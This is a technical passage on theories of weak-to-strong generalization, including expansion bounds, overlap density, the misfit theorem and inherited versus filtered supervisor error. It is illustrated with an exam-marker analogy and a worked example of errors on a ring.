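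A student that is right about chemistry must also disagree with the marker on nearby answers that were marked incorrectly. In the example, this accounts for a large part of the 150 disagreements, so fewer could come from mistakes in chemistry. If we only know about the correctly marked neighbours, all 150 could come from such mistakes. For this case, Lang and colleagues prove a weaker bound of ρ + max(q, d/(c(1 − α))), which is about 26% instead of 17%.

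The table compares the two bounds, with ρ at 5% and q at zero throughout.

| Supervisor's error | Expansion c | Disagreement d | Theorem 4.2 | Correctly labelled neighbours only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 15% | 11.9% | 21.7% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 15% | 16.6% | 25.8% |
| 10% | 0.4 | 15% | 40.0% | 46.7% |
| 30% | 0.8 | 35% | 43.1% | 67.5% |

Lang and colleagues also give a version in which the two kinds of neighbour expand at different rates. In the main example, halving the rate for wrongly labelled neighbours from 0.8 to 0.4 raises the bound to about 23%. Halving the rate for correctly labelled neighbours instead raises it to about 32%, so the links to correct labels matter more.

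Together, the two expansion conditions also rule out a student that copies the marker exactly. When q is zero, a student that is robust on any chemistry answer must disagree with the marker somewhere, whether or not it gets that answer right. A perfect copier would therefore be non-robust on every chemistry answer, which violates the third premise.

This argument assumes that the supervisor's mistakes are mixed in with its correct labels, at least among the neighbours of uncovered inputs. Lang and colleagues describe this as a regular structure, in which uncovered inputs have roughly the right number of correctly and incorrectly labelled neighbours. Co-training is the ideal case. If we define two web pages as neighbours when they have the same words, whatever their links, then a student that uses only the words gives all neighbours the same label, so ρ is zero.

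If words and links are independent given the topic, any kind of text is equally common among the pages that the supervisor labels correctly, labels wrongly and leaves unlabelled. This makes c equal to 1 and q equal to 0 for both kinds of neighbour, and Theorem 4.2 becomes

error on uncovered inputs ≤ (d − α)/(1 − 2α)

This is the same co-training bound as for covered pages. With α = 0.1 and d = 0.15, it is 6.25%. The difference between 6.25% and 17% comes from weaker links and a less robust student.

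### Older bounds that count every abstention as an error

The earlier bound for hand-written rules, which came to 71% when the supervisor covered 80% of the inputs and mislabelled 20% of those, is

(covered share) × 4α(1 − α) + (uncovered share)

The second term counts every uncovered input as an error. In that example, the uncovered fifth of the inputs adds 20 percentage points, although a student guessing between two equally common labels would get half of those inputs right. If the student's error rate on them were 17%, they would add only about 3 points.

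Lang and colleagues' derivation shows that the loss arises because the older bound compares the true label with what one could infer from the rule's output alone. When the rule abstains, its output gives no information about the label, so both labels are equally likely. For each of the two labels, the bound adds the gap between certainty and an even chance, giving ½ + ½ = 1. The bound cannot use the content of the input, which a pretrained student can use.

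### Inputs with one familiar feature and one new one

In co-training, every input has both views. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, Shin, Cooper and Sala consider the case where many inputs have only one.

The *easy* feature is the one that both supervisor and student can use, and the *hard* feature is the one that only the student can use. Overlap inputs contain both features, and the *overlap density* is the share of inputs that are overlap inputs.

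Suppose some of the biology answers are about biochemistry. The marker can judge them by their biology but can't follow their chemical reasoning. A student that can follow it may learn which kinds of chemical reasoning go with a right answer. It can then apply what it learned to pure chemistry answers.

The supervisor's error rate is ε₁ when the easy feature is present and a much higher ε₂ when only the hard feature is present. Shin and colleagues argue that the labels on hard-only inputs are too noisy to teach the hard feature. The useful training data for that feature is therefore limited to the overlap inputs, however large the whole dataset is.

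Their theorem adapts the argument about pseudolabel correction. It requires the correctly labelled overlap inputs to expand, at rate c, to the wrongly labelled hard-only inputs. The student must also fit the overlap labels reasonably well and be robust on most overlap inputs. Its error on covered hard-only inputs is then at most

d_hard + ε₂ − 2cε₂(1 − d_overlap − ρ_overlap)

Here d_hard is the student's disagreement with the supervisor on hard-only inputs. The other two terms are the student's disagreement with the supervisor and the student's non-robust share, both on the correctly labelled overlap inputs.

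Suppose the marker gets 400 of 1,000 hard-only answers wrong, and c is 0.9. Suppose also that the student disagrees with the marker on 5% of the correctly marked overlap answers and is non-robust on another 5%. The student is then right and robust on at least 90% of them, so by expansion it must correct at least 81% of the marker's 400 mistakes, or 324. If it disagrees with the marker on 400 hard-only answers in total, at most 76 of those disagreements are new mistakes. It also leaves at most 76 of the marker's mistakes uncorrected, so it makes at most 152 errors, or 15.2%, compared with the marker's 40%. With these numbers, the theorem guarantees an improvement only if c is above about 0.56.

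There is a second theorem for inputs on which the supervisor abstains, like the pure chemistry answers. It bounds the student's error by

ρ + max(q, d/(c(1 − ε₁)))

where ρ is the non-robust share of the uncovered hard-only inputs and d is the disagreement on overlap inputs. This is Lang and colleagues' weaker coverage bound, with overlap inputs as the source of correct labels. If ρ is 5%, d is 8%, c is 0.8 and ε₁ is 5%, the student is wrong on at most about 16% of the uncovered hard-only inputs.

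Neither bound contains the overlap density, so the theorems would give the same guarantee whether overlap inputs made up 1% or 50% of the data, as long as the other quantities stayed the same. Density matters because a student with few overlap examples may not learn the hard feature, but the evidence for this comes mainly from experiments. The formal version of the correction result assumes that ε₂ is at most one half, so it doesn't cover the exam marker's 71% error rate in statistics.

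### Finding overlap inputs without true labels

Data don't come with labels for "easy" and "hard" features, so Shin and colleagues estimate which of these each input has, in two steps. They first classify inputs as hard-only if the supervising model has low confidence on them. They then compare the numerical representation of each remaining input with those of the hard-only inputs. If it closely resembles at least one of them, they classify the input as an overlap input, and otherwise as easy-only. In both steps, an algorithm sets the threshold at a sudden change in the sorted scores.

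The similarity score provably separates the two kinds of input in a simple model where each kind follows a bell-shaped distribution. The separation grows with the strength of the hard feature and shrinks with noise and the number of dimensions. In this model, a hard-only input gives the supervisor no information, so its confidence is exactly 50%.

This method works best with supervisors who know which subjects they can't judge, and a person may not know this. The exam marker is confident about statistics but usually wrong, so the method would not recognize statistics as a subject the marker can't judge.

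### Experiments with overlap density

For their main test, Shin and colleagues used 19 language datasets. A model with half a billion parameters supervised a student with 8 billion, and they trained only a linear classifier on top of the student's existing representation. The estimated overlap density ranged from 13% on a dataset of tricky paraphrases to 77% on Amazon reviews. For each dataset, they fixed the training set size, at between about 350 and 2,400 examples, and varied the share of overlap inputs from 0 to 100%.

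Students generally became more accurate as the share of overlap inputs rose, but the size of the effect varied by dataset. In some cases the student remained less accurate than its supervisor, in others it roughly matched or slightly beat the supervisor, and in the best cases it came close to a student trained on true labels. The researchers attribute the failures to too few overlap inputs or to errors in detecting them.

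A similar pattern appeared on nine datasets where the supervisor combined several hand-written rules. The estimated densities ranged from 26% to 78%, and the student was a small neural network. The trend was noisier but still visible when decision trees trained on the raw inputs replaced the network. Overlap inputs detected with a neural network also helped train the decision trees, which suggests that overlap is partly a property of the data and not just of one model's representation.

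In these comparisons, a training set with more overlap inputs also has fewer hard-only inputs, whose labels are the least accurate. A student might therefore improve simply because its labels are more accurate.

Simulations help separate the two explanations. Shin and colleagues generated data with known easy and hard features and hid the hard feature from the supervisor. The student improved most on hard-only inputs as they added overlap inputs, which contain both features, to its training set. Adding easy-only inputs, whose labels were reliable, didn't improve its accuracy on hard-only inputs. Adding hard-only inputs didn't help either, because their labels were too noisy. Accurate labels were therefore not enough in this setting, and the student needed inputs that contained both features.

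The simulations also measured the effect of detection errors. If the method mistook hard-only inputs for overlap inputs, the student needed many more examples to learn the hard feature. Mistaking easy-only inputs for overlap inputs did little harm until these inputs made up about 30% of the selection, when the student began to rely too heavily on the easy feature.

Shin and colleagues propose an algorithm that helps a developer collect more overlap inputs by choosing between several sources of data. In each round, it draws from the source with the highest estimated overlap density, plus a bonus for sources that it has rarely tried. They tested it on pairs of sources with overlap densities of 90% and 10%. It beat random selection on some datasets, including Amazon reviews and a set of questions about dialogues, but not all.

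### What has to lie between biology and chemistry

If an answer's only neighbours are its paraphrases, marks on biology answers can't extend to chemistry answers, because a reworded chemistry answer is still about chemistry. The c in Theorem 4.2 is then zero, and the theorem gives no guarantee. Paraphrases would be enough if the marker had skipped answers for a reason that rewording can remove, such as an unfamiliar abbreviation.

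A wider neighbourhood could include answers from different fields with similar reasoning, but it may also group right answers with wrong ones. A student that marks both correctly then gives neighbours different labels, so it counts as non-robust. In the main example, raising c from 0.8 to 1 lowers the bound from 16.6% to 11.9%. But if the wider neighbourhood also raises the non-robust share from 5% to 10%, the bound rises to 17.5% instead. Cai and colleagues' theorem has the same problem, because μ grows whenever close inputs have different true labels.

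The theorems also differ in whether they allow indirect connections. Theorem 4.2 requires direct neighbours, so it doesn't help if most chemistry answers connect to biology only through other chemistry answers. Cai and colleagues allow such chains, since a small set of chemistry answers can expand into the rest of chemistry. But they still require many direct links between the fields. Chemistry makes up half of the combined group, so with c = 1.5 its neighbourhood must cover at least three quarters of the group, which means at least half of the biology answers must have a chemistry neighbour.

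A small amount of biochemistry would not be enough. If only 2% of biology answers have a chemistry neighbour, c can't be higher than 1.02, and the bound exceeds 100% even with μ at 0.001 and γ at 0.8. In Blum and Mitchell's graph, however, a small overlap can spread a label from one subject to the other if the program sees enough unlabelled examples, but only because that version assumes the labels are correct.

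Overlap density uses the strip differently. The student needs enough biochemistry answers to learn the chemical reasoning in them, and the marker has to judge most of those answers correctly. The same reasoning must distinguish right answers from wrong ones in pure chemistry. If a chemical term appears mostly in good biochemistry answers but is equally common in good and bad chemistry answers, the student will learn from correct marks to favour the term, even though it doesn't indicate a right answer in chemistry.

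## How a student filters out errors it cannot represent

In the theory of Charikar and colleagues, the student filters out errors through its representation, without relying on neighbouring labels. The theory therefore doesn't need expansion or robustness, but it does require the student to be able to represent the truth.

### Fitting a line to a marker's scores

Suppose the exam marker now gives scores out of 100 to answers with one, two, three or four correct steps, all equally common. Each correct step should earn 20 points. The marker gives every answer 2 points too many, then adds another 4 points to answers with one or four correct steps and takes 4 points from answers with two or three. The student sees only the number of correct steps in each answer and can only fit a straight line to the scores.

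| Correct steps | True score | Marker's score | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 26 | 22 |
| 2 | 40 | 38 | 42 |
| 3 | 60 | 58 | 62 |
| 4 | 80 | 86 | 82 |

The student can only fit a straight line, so it learns the marker's habit of scoring 2 points too high everywhere, but not the marker's other mistake, which rises at both ends and dips in the middle. The marker's average squared error is 20 and the student's is 4. This improvement of 16 exactly equals the *misfit*, the average squared difference between the student's scores and the marker's.

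The general theorem covers a student that keeps its pretrained representation fixed and trains only a final layer on top of it. The functions that this layer can express must form a *convex* class, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the class is also in the class. Linear functions meet this condition. The student chooses the function with the smallest average squared difference from the weak labels, which mathematicians call the *projection* of the labels onto the class. If the problem is realizable, meaning that the class contains the true function, then

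student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The theorem places no condition on the supervisor, which can use a different representation and make any kind of mistake.

In Lang and colleagues' correction theorem, by contrast, more disagreement with the weak labels raises the bound on the student's error. The two results are consistent because disagreement lowers the student's error only where it corrects the supervisor. If every disagreement is a correction, the student's error rate equals the supervisor's error rate minus the disagreement rate, the same form as the misfit theorem. Lang and colleagues need expansion and robustness to limit the harmful disagreements, whereas Charikar and colleagues assume that the student's function class contains the true function.

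### Why the misfit counts as improvement

Write f for the truth, g for the weak labels and s for the trained student, and let E stand for the average over all inputs. Then

E(g − f)² = E(g − s)² + E(s − f)² + 2E[(g − s)(s − f)]

The left-hand side is the supervisor's error, and the right-hand side is the sum of the misfit, the student's error and a cross term. The theorem follows if the cross term is not negative.

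To check this, move the student a small fraction t of the way towards the truth, which gives the function s + t(f − s). The class is convex and contains both s and f, so it also contains this mixture. The mixture can't fit the weak labels better than s does, because s is the best fit in the class. Writing out that comparison gives

t²E(f − s)² − 2tE[(g − s)(f − s)] ≥ 0

Dividing by t and letting t go to zero gives E[(g − s)(f − s)] ≤ 0. Reversing the sign of the second factor shows that the cross term is at least zero.

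If the class contains all linear functions of the representation, the same argument also works for a small step away from the truth, so the cross term must be exactly zero. The errors then add like the squares in the Pythagorean theorem, which is why the improvement in the table equals the misfit exactly.

### When the student cannot represent the truth

The proof needs a path from the student to the truth that stays inside the class. There is no such path if the marker's scores stay as they are in the table but the true scores are 24, 36, 56 and 84. The marker's only fault is then the 2 points of generosity. The student still learns the same line from the marker's scores, so the misfit is still 16. But the marker's error is now 4 and the student's is 20, because the student has smoothed away a real pattern. The misfit of 16 now equals the increase in error from marker to student, whereas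 in the first case it equaled the decrease.

Charikar and colleagues deliberately produced this reversal by having an eight-layer network supervise a two-layer one. The student's loss in accuracy roughly matched the misfit. When the eight-layer network was the student, they saw a similar loss after cutting the pretraining data from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each. With so little data, the smaller network had learned the better representation. Which model counts as "strong" therefore depends on the quality of its representation and not only on its size.

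They also prove a version for when the true function lies near the class. Let ε be the lowest error of any function in the class. The bound on the student's error then gains terms proportional to √ε and terms that shrink like 1/n^¼, where n is the number of weak labels. Both kinds of term can be large. One part of the √ε penalty in the proof is 2√(εF), where F is the supervisor's error. If ε is 1% of F, this part alone is 20% of F, so the bound can't guarantee an improvement when the misfit is smaller than that. Halving the terms that depend on n takes sixteen times as many labels.

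### From scores to probabilities

The original theorem covers numerical scores and squared error, but most experiments on weak-to-strong generalization use classification. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to loss functions for classification.

They rely on *Bregman divergences*, a family of measures of how far one value is from another. Take a convex curve ψ and draw its tangent at y. The divergence from x to y is the gap between the curve and that tangent at x:

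D(x, y) = ψ(x) − ψ(y) − ψ′(y)(x − y)

If ψ(x) = x², this is the squared difference (x − y)². Another choice of ψ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probabilities p and q:

KL(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers, equals the KL divergence from the true probabilities plus a constant that the student can't change. All Bregman divergences obey a version of the Pythagorean inequality, so the earlier argument carries over. For a convex class that contains the truth,

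student's cross-entropy ≤ supervisor's cross-entropy − KL(student‖supervisor)

The order of the arguments matters because KL divergence isn't symmetric. Ordinary training minimizes KL(supervisor‖student), but the theorem requires the student to minimize KL(student‖supervisor). Suppose the supervisor gives a probability of 0.99 that an answer is correct and the student gives 0.5. The penalty is 0.64 in the ordinary order and 1.61 in the reversed order, so the reversed objective penalizes the student more for being uncertain when the supervisor is confident.

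Convexity is a further obstacle. Classifiers typically end in a *logistic head*, which computes a weighted sum of the representation and converts it into a probability. The average of two logistic heads is usually not a logistic head, so the set of logistic heads isn't convex. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train k heads together and use a weighted average of their probabilities as the student's output. The inequality then holds up to an error that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k, or √(c/k) with c classes. The theorem also requires a mild limit on how close the heads' probabilities can come to 0 or 1.

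This recipe's reversed objective is not convex in the heads' parameters, so training may not find the best combination, whereas ordinary training of a single head is a convex problem. The theorem also assumes that the weak labels are probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. If a person only marks answers "correct" or "incorrect" and we treat these marks as 1 and 0, the reversed divergence is infinite unless the student agrees completely. An exam board would first have to soften the marks, for example to 95% and 5%, and the misfit would depend on the values it chose.

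The guarantee also covers loss, not accuracy. For example, a supervisor might give nine out of ten correct answers a 51% probability of being correct and the tenth 1%, which makes it 90% accurate with a cross-entropy of 1.07. A student that gives eight of the same answers 90% and the other two 45% has a lower cross-entropy of 0.24 but is only 80% accurate. Mulgund and Pabbaraju expect loss and accuracy to improve together in practice, but they say their theory doesn't guarantee it.

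### Which errors the student inherits

An inequality gives only an upper limit on the student's error. For squared error and a linear class, Li and Cai calculate the error exactly. They split the supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent and a remainder that is uncorrelated with everything the student can represent. The student inherits all of the representable part and filters out the remainder. Let A be the error that a student would still have after training on unlimited true labels. Then

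student's error = A + inherited error

improvement over the supervisor = filtered error − A

In the first scoring example, A is 0, the inherited error is 4 and the filtered error is 16. When the true scores follow the marker's curved pattern, A is 16 and there is nothing to filter, so the student's error is 16 higher than the marker's.

Suppose a marker awards extra points for neat handwriting and for long answers, and a student model is trained on those marks using typed transcripts. If handwriting is unrelated to what people write, the student can't represent the handwriting bonus and filters it out. It can easily represent the length bonus, so it learns that in full. More labels from the same marker won't correct this, because they all include the same length bonus.

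This split explains Li and Cai's example, in which the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in each of two situations. Each situation has two equally common supervisors, with squared errors of 8 and 2, and A is 2 throughout.

| Situation | Supervisor's error | Inherited part | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student can't represent the large error | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| | *average 5* | | *average 3* |
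| Student can represent the large error | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| | *average 5* | | *average 6* |

In the first situation, the supervisor with four times the error trains the better student, so a developer who picked the more accurate supervisor would get a student with twice the error.

The same problem affects methods that combine several supervisors and give more weight to the more accurate ones. Suppose one supervisor has a filtered error of 100 and an inherited error of 0.01, another has a filtered error of 0.01 and an inherited error of 1, and their errors are uncorrelated. The combined labels are most accurate when the second supervisor gets 99% of the weight, but the student's error is then A + 0.98. The student's error is lowest, at about A + 0.01, when the first supervisor gets 99% of the weight. Weighting for label accuracy therefore makes the avoidable error about 99 times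 larger, and Li and Cai prove that this ratio can be arbitrarily large.

The exact split holds only for a student that finds the best fit to its labels. Many training methods also shrink a model's outputs towards zero to prevent overfitting, and the supervisor's mistakes can then cancel some of the shrinkage. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the truth is 1 and the student halves every label it receives. It therefore outputs 0.5 when given the correct label, but outputs the truth when given a wrong label of 2. For students like this, ignoring the interaction between shrinkage and supervisor error can lead to the wrong conclusion about whether weak supervision helps.

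### Two truths behind the same labels

The inherited and filtered errors both depend on the truth, which a developer usually doesn't know. In the two versions of the scoring example, the marker's scores, the student's line and the misfit are identical, but the student is better than the marker in one version and worse in the other.

Li and Cai prove that no amount of unlabelled data can solve this problem in general. Their proof uses three independent features, u, z and v, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The student can use u and z but not v. Supervisor 1 gives the score 2u + z + v, and supervisor 2 gives −2u + z − v. The truth is either u/2 + v or its negative, −u/2 − v.

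| Truth | Supervisor 1 | Student of supervisor 1 | Supervisor 2 | Student of supervisor 2 | Best weights for the student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u/2 + v | 3.25 | 4.25 | 11.25 | 8.25 | 5/8 and 3/8 |
| −u/2 − v | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3.25 | 4.25 | 3/8 and 5/8 |

The four middle columns show average squared errors. Training on supervisor 1 raises the error by 1 if the truth is u/2 + v and lowers it by 3 if the truth is the reverse. The misfit is 1 in both cases. A developer who trained any number of students on any mixture of the labels would see the same results under both truths. Any method for deciding whether to train on supervisor 1 must therefore be wrong at least half the time under one of the truths. Any method for choosing the weights must also have an expected error at least 0.25 above the best possible under one of them.

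A developer who knows that the student can represent the truth can tell that training helps, but not which supervisor to trust more. Suppose the truth is either u/2 or −u/2, both of which the student can represent. In both cases, training on supervisor 1 reduces the error by exactly the misfit. But the best weights on the two supervisors are 5/8 and 3/8 in one case and the reverse in the other.

An upper limit on A can also be enough to guarantee improvement, because Li and Cai's formulas imply that a student with a linear class is certain to beat its supervisor if the misfit is more than 4A. This condition is much easier to meet than the earlier bound with √ε. If A is 1% of the supervisor's error, the misfit only has to exceed 4% of that error. In the example with u, z and v, both A and the misfit are 1, so the condition fails and the student may do better or worse than its supervisor.

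Estimating A and choosing between supervisors both require some true labels. With m supervisors and n true labels, the expected extra error from choosing imperfect weights is at most proportional to (m − 1)/n, however many features the student has. A few hundred answers marked by experts could therefore be enough to weight a handful of markers. But a random sample can miss a rare subject. If 1% of answers are about one subject, there is a 37% chance that 100 randomly chosen answers include none of them.

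### Features that supervisor and student share

If the student inherits only the errors it can represent, it should learn more from a supervisor whose mistakes use features the student lacks. Suppose a supervisor uses ten uncorrelated features and has a squared error of 1 on each. A student with all ten features inherits the full error of 10. A student with only four of them inherits an error of 4 and filters out the other 6, provided the truth doesn't depend on the six missing features.

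According to Li and Cai's summary of Dong and colleagues (2025) and Xue and colleagues (2025), the student inherits the supervisor's error in the part of the representation that the two models share, and the error is weaker elsewhere. Dong and colleagues' *Discrepancies Are Virtue* applies this to variance, the part of the supervisor's error that comes from the particular examples it learned from. Xue and colleagues' *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* traces how errors pass between models whose representations differ, and proposes measures that predict trends in weak-to-strong generalization without true labels. These predictions rely on additional assumptions about the representations, so they don't contradict Li and Cai's impossibility result.

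These results imply that differing from the supervisor is itself an advantage for a student. Even a larger student could copy every mistake if it has all of its supervisor's features, but it might not if its features are different.

### When more weak labels make the student worse

A student that uses the same features as its supervisor can still fail to copy it if the student has too few labels. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) show this in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* with two linear models, each trained to use the smallest weights that fit its training labels exactly. The supervisor learns from noisy true labels, and the student learns from the supervisor's predictions on m new inputs.

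If the inputs have p features and the number of labeled inputs, m, is at least p, the labels determine the supervisor's weights completely. The student copies them and does not improve on the supervisor. If m is smaller than p, the student recovers only the part of the supervisor's weights that lies in the m directions its inputs span, so it loses some of the supervisor's knowledge and noise.

Whether this filtering helps depends on how the inputs vary. If they vary equally in all directions, the student keeps the same share, m/p, of signal and noise and can't beat its supervisor. If they vary much more in some directions than in others, the student loses more of the supervisor's weights in the low-variance directions, where noise can outweigh signal.

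In one simulation, the inputs had 400 features and the supervisor learned from 200 noisy labels. The student began to beat its supervisor at about 17 weak labels, and the theory predicts no improvement once the student has 400 weak labels. When the inputs' variance was more concentrated in a few directions, the student needed about 38. When the researchers also increased the noise, the student beat its supervisor with one or two labels, did worse with 3 to 29, and then beat it again. The supervisor's errors in these simulations come from noise and a small training set, not from misconceptions, so the thresholds aren't estimates for human labels. But Zeinalpour and Najafi point to a similar pattern in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge et al., 2025), which found that adding more labels from a weaker language model eventually removed the student's advantage.

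More labels can also help if something else prevents the student from copying the supervisor. In another model, the supervisor and student each represent the inputs with their own set of random features, and the supervisor makes errors because it has too few features. For inputs with 400 dimensions, of which 20 affect the correct output, a supervisor with 16 features and a student with 320, the paper's formulas give the following predictions.

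| Number of weak labels | Does the student beat its supervisor? |
|---|---|
| fewer than 45 | no |
| 45 to 143 | yes |
| 144 to 648 | no |
| 649 or more | yes |

With fewer than 45 labels, the student learns too little of the truth. Between 45 and 143, the shortage of labels filters out enough of the supervisor's error to make up for the truth the student misses. As the number of labels approaches 320, the student has just enough features to fit every label exactly, and its predictions become extremely unstable. Beyond 320, it can no longer fit every label, so its limited features filter out error instead, and additional labels only make the fit more stable.

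Zeinalpour and Najafi call the scarcer of the two resources, labels or features, the *active bottleneck*. As the number of labels grows without limit, the student with 320 features approaches the best fit that those features allow. The misfit theorem describes a student at that limit. With more than 400 labels, a student with more than 400 features would instead copy its supervisor exactly. In this model, unlimited data therefore leads to perfect imitation, as Burns and colleagues expected, only if the student can represent everything its supervisor does.

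## What the theories predict when competence is uneven

Both explanations of weak-to-strong generalization depend on where the supervisor's errors are, so they can lead to opposite predictions for two equally accurate supervisors. The example below, calculated for this report, shows how large the difference can be.

### A ring of 1,000 answers

Suppose 1,000 correct exam answers are arranged in a circle, with similar answers close together. Each answer's neighbours are the ten on each side. The marker wrongly rejects 200 answers, so is 80% accurate. We'll compare scattered errors, where the marker rejects every fifth answer, with regional errors, where the 200 rejections form one unbroken block.

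Suppose first that the student gives each answer the majority mark among 21, the answer's own and those of its 20 neighbours. When the errors are scattered, falling on every fifth answer, each wrongly rejected answer has 16 accepted neighbours and four rejected ones. The majority is therefore 16 to 5 for acceptance, and the student corrects all 200 mistakes. If the errors fall at random instead, a few chance clusters survive, but the student still makes only about one mistake in 1,000 answers.

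With the block, 180 of the rejected answers have no accepted neighbours. The other 20, ten at each end, have at least one. But even the outermost rejected answer has only ten accepted neighbours, against ten rejected neighbours and its own wrong mark, so it is still rejected by 11 votes to 10. The vote corrects none of the errors, and the student is 80% accurate, like the marker.

The pseudolabel correction theorem of Lang and colleagues gives the same contrast. With scattered errors, every accepted answer has four rejected neighbours and every rejected answer has 16 accepted ones. Any set of m accepted answers therefore has 4m links to rejected answers. At most 16 of these links lead to the same rejected answer, so the set reaches at least m/4 rejected answers. There are a quarter as many rejected answers as accepted ones, so the share of rejected answers that the set reaches is at least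 as large as the set's share of accepted answers. The expansion rate c can therefore be as close to 1 as we like.

With the block, 780 of the 800 accepted answers (97.5%) have no rejected neighbours, far above the 45% that the theorem can exempt at this error rate. No positive c satisfies the condition if the class contains a student that is right and robust on exactly these 780 answers, such as one that copies every mark.

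| | Every fifth answer wrong | One block wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong marks with a correctly marked neighbour | 200 | 20 |
| Wrong marks that a local vote corrects | 200 | 0 |
| Correct marks with no wrongly marked neighbour | 0 | 780 |
| Expansion c | almost 1 | 0 |
| Answers on which a copying student is non-robust | 1,000 | 40 |

The last row shows why a block is easy to copy. Suppose training penalizes the student one point for each disagreement with the marker and λ points for each answer on which it is non-robust. A student that gives the true marks, accepting every answer, has a penalty of 200 points whether the errors are scattered or form a block. A student that copies the marker has a penalty of 1,000λ points if the errors are scattered but only 40λ if they form a block. The true marks have the lower penalty once λ exceeds 0.2 for scattered errors and 5 for a block, so training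 has to put 25 times as much weight on consistency to overcome the same number of mistakes when they form a block.

### How much of the block the student can represent

For the misfit theory, suppose the marker gives numerical scores that are 1 point too high on the same 200 answers and exactly right on the others. The student can combine a constant with three pairs of sine and cosine waves, which complete one, two and three cycles around the ring. We assume that the true scores are one such combination.

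As Li and Cai showed, such a student inherits the part of the marker's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. For a block that covers a share w of the ring, the inherited squared error is

w² + 2 × the sum over k = 1, 2, 3 of (sin(πkw)/(πk))²

With w = 0.2, the constant contributes 0.040 to the student's squared error and the three pairs contribute 0.070, 0.046 and 0.020, for a total of 0.176. This is 88% of the marker's average squared error of 0.2. Scattered errors repeat 200 times around the ring, much too often for waves with at most three cycles to fit. The student learns only their average, 0.2, which gives a squared error of 0.04, or 20% of the marker's.

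The average squared errors in different parts of the ring are:

| | Wrongly scored answers | Correctly scored answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Student, scattered errors | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Student, block of errors | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

In both cases, the student is slightly wrong where the marker was perfect. With the block, its scores are about half a point too high just outside the edges. Further away, they alternate between up to 0.12 too low and up to 0.08 too high, because a few smooth waves can't form a sharp step. In the middle of the block, the student's scores are 1.08 points too high, slightly further off than the marker's.

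The same calculation works for simple marks if we code a correct mark as 0 and a wrong one as 1, and round the student's output. When the errors are scattered, the student's output is 0.2 everywhere, which rounds to 0, so it makes no mistakes. When the errors form a block, the student repeats all 200 and adds four more at each end, so its accuracy is 79.2%, compared with the supervisor's 80%. Its squared error is still 12% lower than the supervisor's, as the misfit theorem guarantees.

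A more flexible student copies the block more closely. With ten pairs of waves instead of three, it inherits 95% of the block's squared error, but still only 20% of the scattered errors.

The direction of the errors matters as much as their position. If each of the 200 scores were randomly 1 point too high or too low, a student with three pairs would inherit less than 1% of the squared error on average, even if all 200 were in one block. The misfit theory therefore predicts that a student will improve much more on a person whose scores for statistics answers are erratic than on one who consistently scores them too high.

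### Gaps of medium size

The two theories can make different predictions. Suppose the marker's 200 mistakes form ten blocks of 20, spaced evenly around the ring. A local vote still corrects none of them, because the vote on the outermost answer in each block is again 11 to 10 for the wrong mark. 600 of the 800 correctly marked answers have no wrongly marked neighbours, so c can again fall to zero. But the pattern of errors repeats ten times around the ring, so a student with three pairs of waves learns only the average. It inherits 20% of the squared error and, after rounding, makes no mistakes.

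The expansion theory measures the size of a gap in the supervisor's competence against the size of a neighbourhood, while the misfit theory measures it against the finest pattern the student can represent. An experiment with gaps of several sizes could therefore help to show which mechanism is at work.

The two predictions would agree if the neighbourhood were wider. With 200 neighbours on either side of each answer, the vote would correct even the single large block, because any 401 consecutive answers include at most 200 wrong marks. This works on the ring only because all the answers have the same true mark. In a real exam, neighbourhoods this wide would cover several fields and mix right answers with wrong ones.

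### Gaps that border familiar subjects and gaps that don't

A sufficiently consistent student can correct the block on the ring because the block borders correctly marked answers at both ends. A student that gives even one answer a different mark from the rest is non-robust on at least 21 answers: that answer and its 20 neighbours. If training keeps the number of non-robust answers below 21, the student has to give all 1,000 answers the same mark. It accepts them all, because that causes 200 disagreements with the marker, while rejecting them all would cause 800.

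The correct marks reach the middle of the block through chains of neighbours. Cai and colleagues' theorem allows such chains, but Lang and colleagues' theorems don't. In the exam, the chain might run from biology answers that contain a simple average, through biology answers with a full statistical test, to pure statistics.

Such a chain can also spread mistakes in the other direction. If a student reproduces the block only approximately, its errors outside the block are largest right next to the edges, so a developer should expect new mistakes in the subjects closest to the gap.

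If the gap has no neighbours outside it, a student that copies the wrong marks in the gap is consistent everywhere, so no value of λ gives the true marks a lower loss.

The misfit theory is no more encouraging if the student's representation identifies the subject, as a language model's probably does. Suppose one feature equals 1 inside the gap and 0 elsewhere. The student can use this feature to reproduce the marker's average error inside the gap without learning any error outside it. If the marker is 1 point too generous on every answer in the gap, the student inherits all of this error. If the error varies between answers, the student still filters out any variation around the average that it can't represent.

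A better representation can therefore make the student less accurate in the gap. The student with three pairs of waves filtered out 12% of the block's error only because it couldn't represent exactly where the block began.

### Wrong more than half the time

Lang and colleagues' theorems require the supervisor's error rate to be strictly between zero and one half in each subset of inputs. If all 1,000 answers on the ring form one subset, the marker's error rate is 20%, which meets this premise, but the block then violates the expansion condition. If we divide the ring into five subsets of 200, one of which is the block, the error rate is 100% in the block and zero in the other four, and both values are outside the permitted range. Choosing different subsets changes which premise fails but doesn't produce a guarantee.

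Few people are wrong every time, even in a subject they understand badly. If the mistakes inside the block are mixed randomly among correct marks, a local vote works like the earlier majority vote of eleven, which removed almost all mistakes when the marker was right 80% of the time but added mistakes when the marker was right 29% of the time. Consistency therefore helps in a subject where a person is merely weak, but makes a misconception worse.

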